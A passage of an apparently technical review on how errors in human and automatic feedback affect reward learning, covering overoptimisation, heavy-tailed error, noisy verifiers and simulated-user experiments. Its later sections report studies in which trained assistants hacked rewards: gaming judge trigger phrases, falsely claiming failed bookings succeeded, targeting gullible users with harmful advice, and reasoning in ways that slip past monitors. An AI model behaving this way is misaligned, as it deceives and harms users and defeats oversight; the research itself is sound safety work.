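Within each style, users still prefer right answers to wrong ones, with a J of 0.55 for candid answers and 0.40 for flattering ones. The overall J is also positive. If half the answers are candid, users approve of 73% of all right answers and 35% of all wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.38. A designer who measured only this would expect slow progress. Instead, the policy would switch to flattery, accuracy would fall from 70% to 60%, and J would rise slightly to 0.40. The designer can detect the problem only by measuring the error rates separately for each kind of answer the policy can choose.

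The amount of harm depends on what the policy can change. Answers that are both correct and flattering earn the most approval, 0.90, so an assistant that could be correct at will would learn to be correct and flattering. On a hard question, however, changing an answer's tone is much easier than making it correct.

### Choosing the best of 16

The argument that random error averages out assumes a fresh error each time a response is scored. But a reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so if users' random errors in its training data have raised that score, they become a lasting bias in the reward model that training can exploit.

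*Best-of-n* selection shows how much quality a fixed proxy can still deliver. The policy writes n responses, and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In a simple model, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy equals quality plus independent, normally distributed error. If the correlation between proxy and quality is ρ, a response whose proxy score is z standard deviations above average has an expected quality ρz above average.

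If quality is normally distributed, the best of 16 independent samples is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing among the 16 by a proxy that has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality gains half as much, 0.88 standard deviations, which is barely better than choosing the best of three by true quality.

If the proxy's correlation with quality is 0.5, the error has three times the variance of quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that selection then favours quality and error in proportion to their variances. A quarter of the winner's lead in proxy score is real quality, and the rest is lucky error. The winner is therefore worse than its proxy score suggests, but under these assumptions choosing from more candidates still improves quality. The best of 1,000 by the same proxy gains 1.62 standard deviations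 in quality.

### Quality that rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard for answer quality, because collecting enough human judgements was too expensive. They labelled pairs of answers with this model, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better, and trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, with either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept improving. They call this *overoptimisation*.

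They described the curves in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy's response probabilities have moved from the original ones. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score was

best-of-n: d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data, and β is smaller for larger proxies. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

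The labels had no added errors, so the decline came entirely from the proxies' failure to reproduce the gold model. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to policies moving away from the kinds of answers the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Real users' errors would add to this problem.

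Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods.

More feedback helps, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the attainable gain grows roughly as

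√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the designer allows. Raising K beyond about log M brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the attainable gain by only about 41%. Their experiments, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, fit the predicted dependence on M closely. The pattern persisted when simulated random error flipped 33.6% of the labels. These flips were most likely between answers with nearly equal gold scores, so they are milder than errors that favour one kind of answer.

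### Heavy-tailed error

One possible reason for a decline is that the error isn't normally distributed. Selection favors extreme values, so the result depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

Suppose a response's proxy score of 10 is the sum of its quality and an error. If both follow a standard normal distribution, it is about 70 billion times more likely that each contributed 5 than that the quality was average and the error was 10, because two large values are far more probable than one very large value. If the error instead follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, average quality with an error of 10 is about 20,000 times more likely than an even split. In that case, the extreme score is evidence of an extreme error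 and gives almost no information about quality.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of responses scoring above a threshold returns to the average for all responses as the threshold rises, so the whole gain from selection disappears in the limit. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, average quality instead keeps rising as far as the range of possible responses allows.

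Limiting the KL divergence from the original policy does not prevent the failure. Suppose that the original policy's average reward is 0 and that one in a million of its responses has a reward above 1,000. A policy that gives such responses one time in a thousand raises the average reward by about 1 or more, at a KL divergence of only 0.006. If one response in a trillion has a reward above a million, giving such responses one time in a million raises the average by a similar amount, at a KL divergence of about 0.00001. The policy can gain a large reward while remaining almost identical to the original, and its ordinary answers need not improve.

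Whether this happens in practice depends on the reward model. Kwa and colleagues examined two and found their rewards mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for texts that one of the models scores unusually highly. A policy that used the best of these texts 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 in average reward, at a KL divergence of about 13. But they could not search every text, and rewards from other sources may have heavier tails.

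Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, classified the outcomes of best-of-n more finely, assuming that quality has an upper limit and that error is independent of quality. With normal error, quality keeps improving towards the limit as n grows. With Laplace error, whose tails shrink exponentially, quality levels off below the limit, and with heavy-tailed error it eventually returns to the average. In simulations with t-distributed errors of two and a half to six degrees of freedom, quality declined at all six correlations they tried. Higher correlations delayed and reduced the decline but did not prevent it. In public collections of real answers scored by learned reward models, they found few such declines, all in code generation. Each collection had only 32 answers per prompt, so they would have missed declines that begin at larger n.

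If most reward models have light tails, heavy tails probably don't explain the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest instead that the error depends on quality. Gui and colleagues show how damaging this dependence can be, even when the error is normally distributed and averages zero at every level of quality. If the error's spread is largest at one level, strong selection converges on that level, because the most extreme scores come from there. When a proxy's error varies most for bad answers, picking the highest-scoring answer can be worse than picking at random. In one simulation where quality declined in this way, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

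### Correlation under the old policy

A correlation describes a proxy together with a particular set of responses. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers:

| Answer | How often the original policy gives it | Quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

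Over the original policy's answers, the correlation between reward and quality is 0.88, because nearly all of them are A or B and the reward ranks those two correctly. Yet a policy trained to maximise the reward would always give C to gain an extra 0.02 in reward, and average quality would fall from 0.74 to 0.40. Under best-of-n selection, quality follows the familiar pattern of rising and then falling. It averages 0.84 for the best of 4, 0.76 for the best of 16 and 0.47 for the best of 100, because C is more likely to be among the candidates as their number grows. At 16 candidates, this proxy gains about 0.12 standard deviations of quality, whereas the proxy with normal error gained 0.88 standard deviations with a correlation of only 0.5.

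*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds a definition of reward hacking on this. It requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward over the behaviour of some *base policy*, such as the assistant before training. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars regulate traffic where a side road joins a motorway. The true aim is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving, commuting time tended to fall as average speed rose. The trained cars learned to block the side road, so motorway traffic flowed freely while everyone behind them waited indefinitely.

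Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation measured on their behaviour did not reveal the problem. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in all five environments they tested, including one in which a language model was trained on a learned reward. The proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but unrestricted training on the proxy lowered the true reward.

They also prove how far a correlation can be trusted. For an assistant that gives a single answer, let π₀ be the base policy, π the new one, and

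χ² = Σ π(y)² / π₀(y) − 1,

which becomes large when the new policy often gives answers that used to be rare. Measuring each gain in standard deviations under the base policy,

gain in quality ≥ (1/ρ) · [gain in proxy − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)].

In the three-answer example, a policy that always gives A has a χ² of about 1. The bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.55 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 1.0. A policy that always gives C has a χ² of 49. The bound then allows a loss of up to 2.4 standard deviations, and the actual loss is 2.2.

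KL divergence distinguishes these two policies much less sharply, at 0.7 for always giving A and 3.9 for always giving C. In the heavy-tailed example, it fell almost to zero, while χ² would have stayed at about 1. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly proves that limiting the Rényi divergence, a relative of χ², restrains the growth of certain heavy-tailed rewards where a KL limit can fail.

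The KL and χ² penalties differed little in practice in the language-model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues. Training without a penalty reduced the true reward from the base policy's 16.4 to 9.2, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.8 and the best χ² penalty to 16.9. Both penalties prevented the collapse, but neither improved much on the base policy.

To use the bound, a designer needs to estimate ρ, which requires independent judgements of quality for a sample of the base policy's answers. Once training has moved the policy far enough, fresh feedback on its new answers is more informative. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the gain from reinforcement learning if α and β stay the same in every round. The extra rounds would counteract the decline caused by unfamiliar answers,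 but not the ordinary random error that halves the gain from picking the best of 16.

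## Experiments that add known errors to the reward

These predictions are hard to test on real users because nobody knows which of their judgements are wrong. Researchers therefore start from a reward they know to be right and corrupt a chosen share of it. They train one policy on the corrupted reward and another on the clean one, then score both with the clean reward. Apart from chance differences between runs, the errors account for the gap between the two scores. Rad and colleagues tested J this way.

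Most recent experiments of this kind use automatic checkers, which run a program against unit tests or compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key. Researchers call training with such checkers *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. A checker can grade huge numbers of attempts cheaply and usually makes few enough errors to provide a clean baseline, but the baseline still needs checking. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of checker errors, reports that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a popular set of programming exercises, are wrong.

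Checkers lack many of the traits that make users difficult to learn from. A checker grades every attempt, whereas users rate few answers and choose which ones. Users may also rate hastily or out of politeness, and they may judge more than correctness, which is all a checker tests. These experiments also usually train the policy directly on the checker's verdicts, rather than on a reward model's predictions of them. They can therefore show how a given pattern of errors affects a learning algorithm, but not which patterns users produce.

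### Random flips in a coding task

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on 374 short Python problems. The model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and a program's reward was the share of three unit tests that it passed. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, there was a set probability that the researchers would flip every test result for all 16 programs, turning passes into failures and failures into passes. Afterwards they scored the model on 90 other problems with the correct test results, averaging over two late checkpoints of three to six training runs per setting.

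| Chance of a flip | J | Score | Difference from clean (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.890 | | |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The model scored about 0.49 before training, so flipping 20% of the groups reduced a 40-point gain by less than one point, and flipping 30% reduced it by about two. The intervals are wide enough that a true loss of almost three points at 20% would fit the data. They also cover only the variation between training runs, not that from the choice of the 90 test problems.

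The error rate overstates how severe the errors were, because the researchers never corrupted the −0.25 penalty for answers without a block of code, and early answers often ran out of space before they reached any code. Part of the 40-point gain may therefore have come from learning to finish, which the model could learn at any error rate.

The other feature is that the rewards for all 16 programs in a group flipped together. The training algorithm was again GRPO, which gives each attempt a value relative to its group. Flipping the whole group reverses the sign of every value, so on average the learning signal keeps its direction and its size is proportional to J.

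Flipping rewards independently is worse than flipping them for the whole group. Suppose that all 16 programs are correct. If the whole group's rewards flip, every program gets zero, so none differs from the average and the policy learns nothing from the problem. If only one program's reward flips, the group average is 15/16 and the standard deviation is 0.25. The flipped program then gets a value of −3.75 and each of the others gets +0.25, so training pushes hard against a correct program. These pushes average out over many problems, but they add a lot of variance.

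The results fit this account. With a 10% chance of error, the final score was 0.883 when whole groups flipped, 0.863 when single programs flipped and 0.852 when single test results flipped, compared with 0.884 for clean training. The independent settings had only two runs each, but independent errors at a 10% rate seem to have done at least as much harm as group-wide errors at 30%. The reassuring figures in the table are for group-wide errors, which users would rarely make because their slips of the finger are independent of each other. A rater who misunderstands a request and therefore misjudges every answer to it would come closer to making this kind of error.

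Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with a model judge that read the program and predicted whether each test would pass. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the trained model's best score was 0.871, not far below the 0.900 of clean training. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, the score peaked early at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising, as happens in overoptimisation. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the passes, but the smaller one also approved more failures. There was only one run with each judge, and each judged the output of a different policy, so the comparison does not isolate the cause of the difference.

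### Wrong answer keys

A month earlier, Zhu and Kang (2026) had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They were responding to reports that a model could learn mathematics almost as well from wrong answer keys as from correct ones. In the best-known case, training on answers that were supposedly all wrong had come within 5% of training on correct answers on MATH-500, a standard set of problems.

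They checked a random 20 of these supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and sometimes the checker had failed to recognise the same answer in different notation. They used two versions of GPT-5 and manual checks to remove 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems whose keys were actually wrong. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that had produced the wrong answers, on these problems. Each problem kept the same wrong answer throughout training.

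A model trained with every key wrong scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained with clean keys, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. The average loss grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. With half the keys wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five existing algorithms designed to make training more stable or less sensitive to errors. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than ordinary GRPO with clean keys.

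The model's average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong answer keys than with correct ones, because it already tended to give those wrong answers. Its responses also became shorter and less varied. Given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than before training. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which training rewards the model for mistakes it already makes.

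They also studied errors that people had made in BIRD, a public dataset for translating questions into SQL, the language of database queries. In a random sample of 600 examples, they found and corrected errors in 372, or 62%. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones. This is probably the most realistic result in either paper, since nobody added the errors for an experiment. However, the errors came from annotators writing reference answers, not from users reacting to a response.

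### Redrawn errors and fixed errors

The obvious difference is that Plesner and colleagues redrew their errors at each encounter, whereas Zhu and Kang kept theirs fixed. Zhu and Kang consider random flips unrealistic because a rule-based checker that rejects a correct answer today will reject it again tomorrow. Plesner and colleagues agree that their own experiments do not cover errors that persist.

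Redrawing the errors at each encounter helps. Plesner and colleagues' settings imply that the model met each problem about 33 times. With a 20% chance of a flip, almost every problem would have had correct rewards at most encounters. With a 40% chance, about one problem in eight would have had wrong rewards at more than half of them. Zhu and Kang's model went through its problems three times, and more passes would not have corrected any of the wrong answer keys. A user's mistaken thumbs-down also becomes a fixed error if developers store it and train on the same log repeatedly.

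At a 10% error rate, however, the two results are compatible. Zhu and Kang's model lost 1.5 points and Plesner and colleagues' lost 0.6, with an interval that extends to 3.0. The tasks also differed. At a 50% error rate, the wrong keys did far less damage than the flips.

The difference in J explains why. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time, gives the incorrect answer listed in the key 20% of the time, and gives other wrong answers 40% of the time. The wrong key rejects every correct answer but accepts only a third of the wrong ones. If half of all problems have such keys, the false-negative rate is 0.50 and the false-positive rate is 0.17, so J is 0.33, compared with zero when half the rewards are flipped.

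But J fails when every key is wrong. J is then −0.33, which implies that wrong answers should gradually replace right ones. This did not happen to Zhu and Kang's model on new problems. A likely reason is that the wrong answers to different problems have little in common, so a model can learn them without learning to answer other problems wrongly.

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on problems of which half had wrong answer keys. At first, the model improved about as quickly on those problems as on the others, because what it learned from the correct keys carried over. Its performance on the problems with wrong keys fell behind only later.

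Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested fixed errors more directly in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. They replaced a share of the answer keys with the model's most frequent wrong answer and left them in place. In most settings, accuracy stayed close to that of clean training with up to 30% of the keys wrong, which suggests that fixed errors alone are not enough to cause serious harm. A Llama model trained on mathematics and a Qwen model trained on graph puzzles deteriorated once half the keys were wrong. The Llama model's training reward rose about equally fast at every error rate, which suggests that it was memorising the keys, including the wrong ones.

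Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to earlier training. Qwen's developers had trained its mathematical versions on a trillion extra tokens of mathematics, whereas neither model had seen much material like the graph puzzles. The effect of random flips also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% after clean training. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, although J was still 0.4.

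Whether an error is fixed therefore explains only part of the difference. Yang and colleagues propose a second distinction, which is whether the model ever gives the wrong answer in the key. If it never does, every attempt earns zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If it sometimes does, training reinforces that answer. To create keys of the second kind, they took wrong answers from the model as it trained, so the keys kept changing but still followed the model's mistakes.

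Wasting problems can also lower accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained a model on 800 problems, some with wrong answer keys that it was unlikely to match. Its average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems was 44.5% when a tenth of the keys were wrong and 36.1% when half were. This drop is surprising because Rahman and colleagues' Qwen models learned about as much mathematics from 8 problems as from 2,048. The results may differ because Rahman and colleagues repeated the 8 problems to fill every training batch, whereas problems with useless keys took up places in Yang and colleagues' batches.

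Zhu and Kang's most extreme result fits the distinction less well. When they replaced the keys with random answers, such as a whole number between 1 and 1,000, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its accuracy before training. Most of these keys should have been harmless because the model's answers would rarely match them. Perhaps the rare matches caused the drop, since GRPO gives a single success among 16 attempts a value of +3.75, even when the answer makes no sense.

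### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Gupta and Joshi conclude from the 58 studies they reviewed that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. They attribute the conflicting results of 2026 to this difference, since one group studied random flips and the other studied wrong answer keys that followed the model's own mistakes. This explanation is correct but incomplete, because Rahman and colleagues used the same sort of wrong keys and found considerable tolerance. The synthesis is more convincing about a worse kind of error, a false positive that the policy can learn to cause.

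*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) adds known errors to the reward in simple arithmetic tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi, a model trained with a clean checker solved 85.6% of the problems. When the checker also accepted any response containing the word "python", the trained model solved 0.6%. A checker that also accepted any response opening with "Certainly" held accuracy at 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the original policy used the trigger word, multiplied by how much the word raised the reward. A trigger word that worked only half the time did no such damage, because it did not raise the reward enough.

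A measurement made before training can miss this problem. If one wrong answer in a hundred contains the trigger and the checker makes no other errors, the false-positive rate is 1% and J is 0.99. Once every answer contains the trigger, the false-positive rate is 100% and J is zero. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* therefore warns that neither the overall error rate nor J predicts how training will go when errors are systematic, the paper's term for errors that depend on a property of the response. Such errors are a form of bias.

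Model judges have accidental triggers, which are features of a response that make the judge more likely to approve it. In one case that Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy learned to write "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs because the judge tended to approve responses that opened this way. In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. By contrast, unit tests that passed some faulty programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on other problems. Those false positives did not become more common over 800 training steps, so the policy apparently found no general way to produce them.

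False negatives can also change behaviour. When a checker rejected answers in English, the policy learned to answer in Chinese. This was fairly harmless, since the answers could still be correct. In user feedback, errors triggered by flattery are more worrying.

The evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few trained models with more than 32 billion parameters. Qwen models sometimes improve even when the reward contains no information. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but did little for other model families. This may be partly because the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. A small drop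 in accuracy under noisy rewards is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from them. Zhu and Kang's comparison with a reward for boxed answers is a useful control because it shows how much of the gain requires no information about correctness.

### Six types of simulated feedback

These experiments all corrupt one kind of feedback, a verdict on correctness. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* compares six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments: six with a jointed body that has to move, one with a robot arm and three with a car in traffic. Each environment has a known reward. The researchers used this reward and well-trained policies (the experts) to generate 10,000 pieces of feedback of each type, then corrupted the feedback in the following ways.

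| Feedback | How the researchers simulated it | How they added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | The total reward of up to 50 steps, converted to a score from 1 to 10 | A random amount added to the score |
| Comparison | Whichever of two stretches of behaviour earned more, leaving out near ties | Random amounts added to both rewards, which flips the choice if their order changes |
| Demonstration | The best attempt by an expert from a saved starting point | Random amounts added to the recorded positions and actions |
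| Correction | A stretch of behaviour paired with an expert's better attempt from the same point | As for comparisons |
| Description | The average reward of a cluster of similar situations and actions | A random amount added to the average |
| Descriptive preference | Whichever of two clusters had the higher average | As for comparisons |

They trained a reward model on each type of feedback, then used each reward model to train a new policy. Without noise, descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best policies, although demonstrations did best in Swimmer, where a snake-like body has to move through a fluid. In three environments, at least one type of feedback produced policies that matched the experts. In others, including Swimmer, every type produced policies that did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

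Descriptions succeeded largely because of how the researchers simulated them. A rating summarises up to 50 steps in one number, so the reward model has to infer which steps were good, whereas a description gives the average reward for a single kind of step, which is almost the reward function itself. Real users could hardly provide 10,000 such averages, and the researchers acknowledge that collecting descriptions from people would be difficult.

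Noise reduced the correlation between learned and true reward most for ratings and comparisons. The correlation was more stable for descriptions. It also changed little for demonstrations, but it was low to begin with. Noise often harmed the policies trained on these rewards less than the correlations suggested. Policies trained on descriptions were the most robust. Noise strongly affected them only in Swimmer, where it improved them. Moderate noise sometimes helped policies trained on corrections too. The researchers suspect that the noise kept the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences.

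Even without noise, a learned reward's correlation with the true reward was a poor guide to how well the resulting policy performed. In Ant, an environment with a four-legged body, the learned rewards correlated strongly with the true reward but produced poor policies. In Humanoid, some rewards with a low correlation produced policies that performed close to the experts. Correlation had the same weakness in the three-answer example.

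The ranking of feedback types by sensitivity to noise also depends on how the researchers matched the noise across types. They used the same relative scale for each, but the same scale may not represent equally careless people. The added noise flips comparisons mainly when two stretches of behaviour are nearly equal. The researchers note that this may understate human error, since people also press the wrong button when the difference is large. Comparisons remained relatively effective with fewer than 10,000 pieces of feedback, while ratings and descriptions lost more of their effectiveness.

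Combining the feedback types gave mixed results. The researchers put the six reward models on a common scale and averaged them, with or without extra weight for the more certain models. In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged body has to run, the combination matched the best single type. In Walker2d, a similar task, it did no better than the average single type. Earlier trials in HalfCheetah suggest that the choice of types matters more than their number. Every pair without corrections, the weakest type there, did better than either type alone, whereas combinations that included corrections did less well.

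This experiment could not test whether combining types of feedback cancels their biases, because the feedback contained no human biases. It was all simulated from the known reward or from experts trained on it, and the noise was random. None of the feedback was unintentional either. The six types correspond to things people do on purpose to teach a system, and the simulated teacher never stayed silent, left early or reacted to anything except the quality of the behaviour.

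## Experiments with simulated users

Researchers can give simulated users the human faults that those ten environments lacked. For example, they can instruct a language model to play a customer who hates bad news, or a patient who wants permission to drink, and have it rate an assistant's answers. Because they know what the assistant actually did and how the user's judgement is flawed, they can trace a failure to its cause.

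Simulation also allows experiments that would be hard to justify on people. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained assistants on simulated feedback about addiction, theft and violence. Deploying each new version to real users would have been very costly and possibly unethical. Simulated users may also become a source of training data. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a study of language models that compete for audiences, notes a growing body of work suggesting that optimising models with simulated users is promising.

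### An assistant trained on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already undergone safety training. In each round, the assistant talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated its answers from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The top-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up, the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and the rest as unrated. The KTO algorithm, which needs only individual labels rather than side-by-side comparisons, then made thumbs-up answers more likely and thumbs-down answers less likely. The next round used the updated assistant, and training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

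The conversations started from about 128,000 different openings, written by another language model, in four settings.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as drinking or stealing | To encourage the wish, and sometimes to help carry it out |
| Booking | Apparent success: the booking tool always failed, but users could not see the error | To claim that the booking had gone through, to talk users out of it, or to carry on as if nothing had failed |
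| Advice on actions | The good mood that followed a risky action, which always went well at first | To leave out the dangers, so that more users took the risk |
| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before this training, the assistant almost always behaved acceptably, apart from some of its advice on actions and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful answers appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. One trained assistant encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of their anti-rejection drug. Another praised Stalin to a user who had asked whether political violence was sometimes necessary.

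The same thing happened with three Gemma-2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. It also happened, more slowly and less reliably, with an algorithm that only imitates the best-rated conversations. A quirk of one model or algorithm is therefore unlikely to be responsible. Longer conversations of up to ten turns did not make the harm noticeably worse, but training on them was unstable, so this is weak evidence that longer conversations are safe.

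The users' errors had different causes in different settings. Carroll (2024) explains in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* that only some people would reward a therapist for approving of their drug use, whereas anyone can be fooled by a false claim about a booking if they can't check it at the time.

### When only 2% of users reward harmful answers

Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Some were *gameable*, meaning that a harmful answer could win their approval, and the rest approved of appropriate answers. The assistant also saw notes on each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

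Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained assistant gave them harmful answers and behaved normally with everyone else. The researchers showed this with two versions of a restaurant owner who kept losing his temper, identical except for the character traits in the notes. The assistant offered to help the independent owner find the causes of his anger, but told the gullible one that his staff were incompetent and that his wife should be more submissive. According to the researchers' blog post of the same title, the amount of harm to gameable users barely depended on how many there were.

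A short calculation explains why. Let g be the share of gameable users, R_g their average feedback and R_o the average feedback of the others. Training raises

g · R_g + (1 − g) · R_o.

If the assistant can tell gameable users from the others, it can answer each group differently and raise its ratings from both. When the share of gameable users, g, is small, the assistant learns about them more slowly, but the answers that please them most stay the same. If the assistant can't tell the groups apart, a harmful answer raises the average rating only if g times the gain from gameable users exceeds (1 − g) times the loss from the others. With g at 0.02, the gain has to be more than 49 times the loss. Ratings ran from 1 to 10, so the gain could be at most 9 points, and a harmful answer would lower the average rating if it lowered other users' ratings by more than about 0.18 points.

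Follow-up experiments, in which half the users were gameable, tested how much information the assistant needed to target them. In one version, the notes about users were removed and both groups opened with identical messages, so the assistant could distinguish them only by how they replied. It gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. In another version, the only clue was that gameable users' notes mentioned something red and the others' notes mentioned something blue. The assistant learned to target the "red" users faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible, possibly because the word "gullible" had at first made it more careful.

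Williams and colleagues described the result more cautiously when they published the paper at a conference in 2025. They said that training can produce this targeting if the context reveals who is gameable, and that the strength of the effect depends partly on how easy those users are to identify. In their blog post, they argue that the number of gameable users probably matters more than their share. If so, the problem gets worse as a product grows. If 2% of a million users are gameable, that is 20,000 people, but a developer who read 100 random conversations would find only about two with gameable users, and would have a 13% chance of finding none.

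### Why safety training and filtering helped only in part

Mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training reduced the harm only slightly, even when it made up 75% of the data. One likely reason is that the safety data and the feedback rewarded different behaviour in different contexts, so the assistant could satisfy both.

Adding safety data improved the assistant's results on standard safety tests. In one test, the chance of at least one toxic result among 25 completions of a sentence was 12% before feedback training and 18% after therapy training in which every user was gameable. With safety data mixed in, it was 4%, although the assistant still encouraged harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. The assistant trained with 2% gameable users scored 10%, and looked slightly safer than the original model because the test contained no gameable users.

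Filtering worked somewhat better. Before each update, GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, removed conversations in which the assistant had behaved harmfully. The researchers tried several sets of instructions for the judge, and one variant used the rejected answers as negative examples. No version was clearly the best, and they failed for two reasons.

In therapy talk and politics, the judge detected most of the harmful answers, but the assistant learned to give them anyway. Among the answers that passed the filter, slightly more permissive ones still got higher ratings, and the assistant generalised from this pattern to answers far worse than any it had been trained on. By the end of therapy training, the judge was rejecting almost every conversation. Removing the worst examples is therefore not enough if users' ratings of the acceptable ones are also biased.

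In the booking setting, the judge missed much of the deception, even though it had access to the failed tool call and its instructions described hiding an error from the user as deceptive. The filter stopped the assistant from claiming false bookings, but the assistant then learned to discourage users from booking at all. It told one user who wanted a film festival pass that subtitles could be tiring and suggested starting with a shorter film. This is harder to detect than a false booking, which the user would discover on arrival. Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole, because the users still reward manipulation after a filter has removed one form of it.

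Asking the assistant to write out its reasoning before answering did not solve the problem either. It occasionally wrote that it was exploiting a user's weakness, but far more often it argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. A monitor that searched the reasoning for admissions of bad intent would have missed most cases.

### How realistic the simulated users were

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated feedback doesn't represent users in general. A real booking tool doesn't fail every time, and risky actions don't reliably go well at first. But they argue that a small minority of users giving such feedback would be enough, and give four reasons to expect one: some people prefer validation, some judge an answer before its bad effects appear, some cannot see what the system did, and some deliberately reward bad behaviour. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) supports the last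 reason, finding that a small volume of malicious feedback from ordinary users can spread false information through a model's answers.

This reply is a convincing argument that the failure can happen, but it provides little evidence about how often it would. The simulated minority was unusually easy to learn from, because the same kind of person always rewarded the same kind of answer and the notes identified them. Feedback was also plentiful, since the procedure labelled an eighth of all conversations, whereas the developers studied by Nam and colleagues rated 0.6% of turns. A model might therefore learn targeting more slowly from real feedback, or fail to learn it where the signs identifying such users are too faint.

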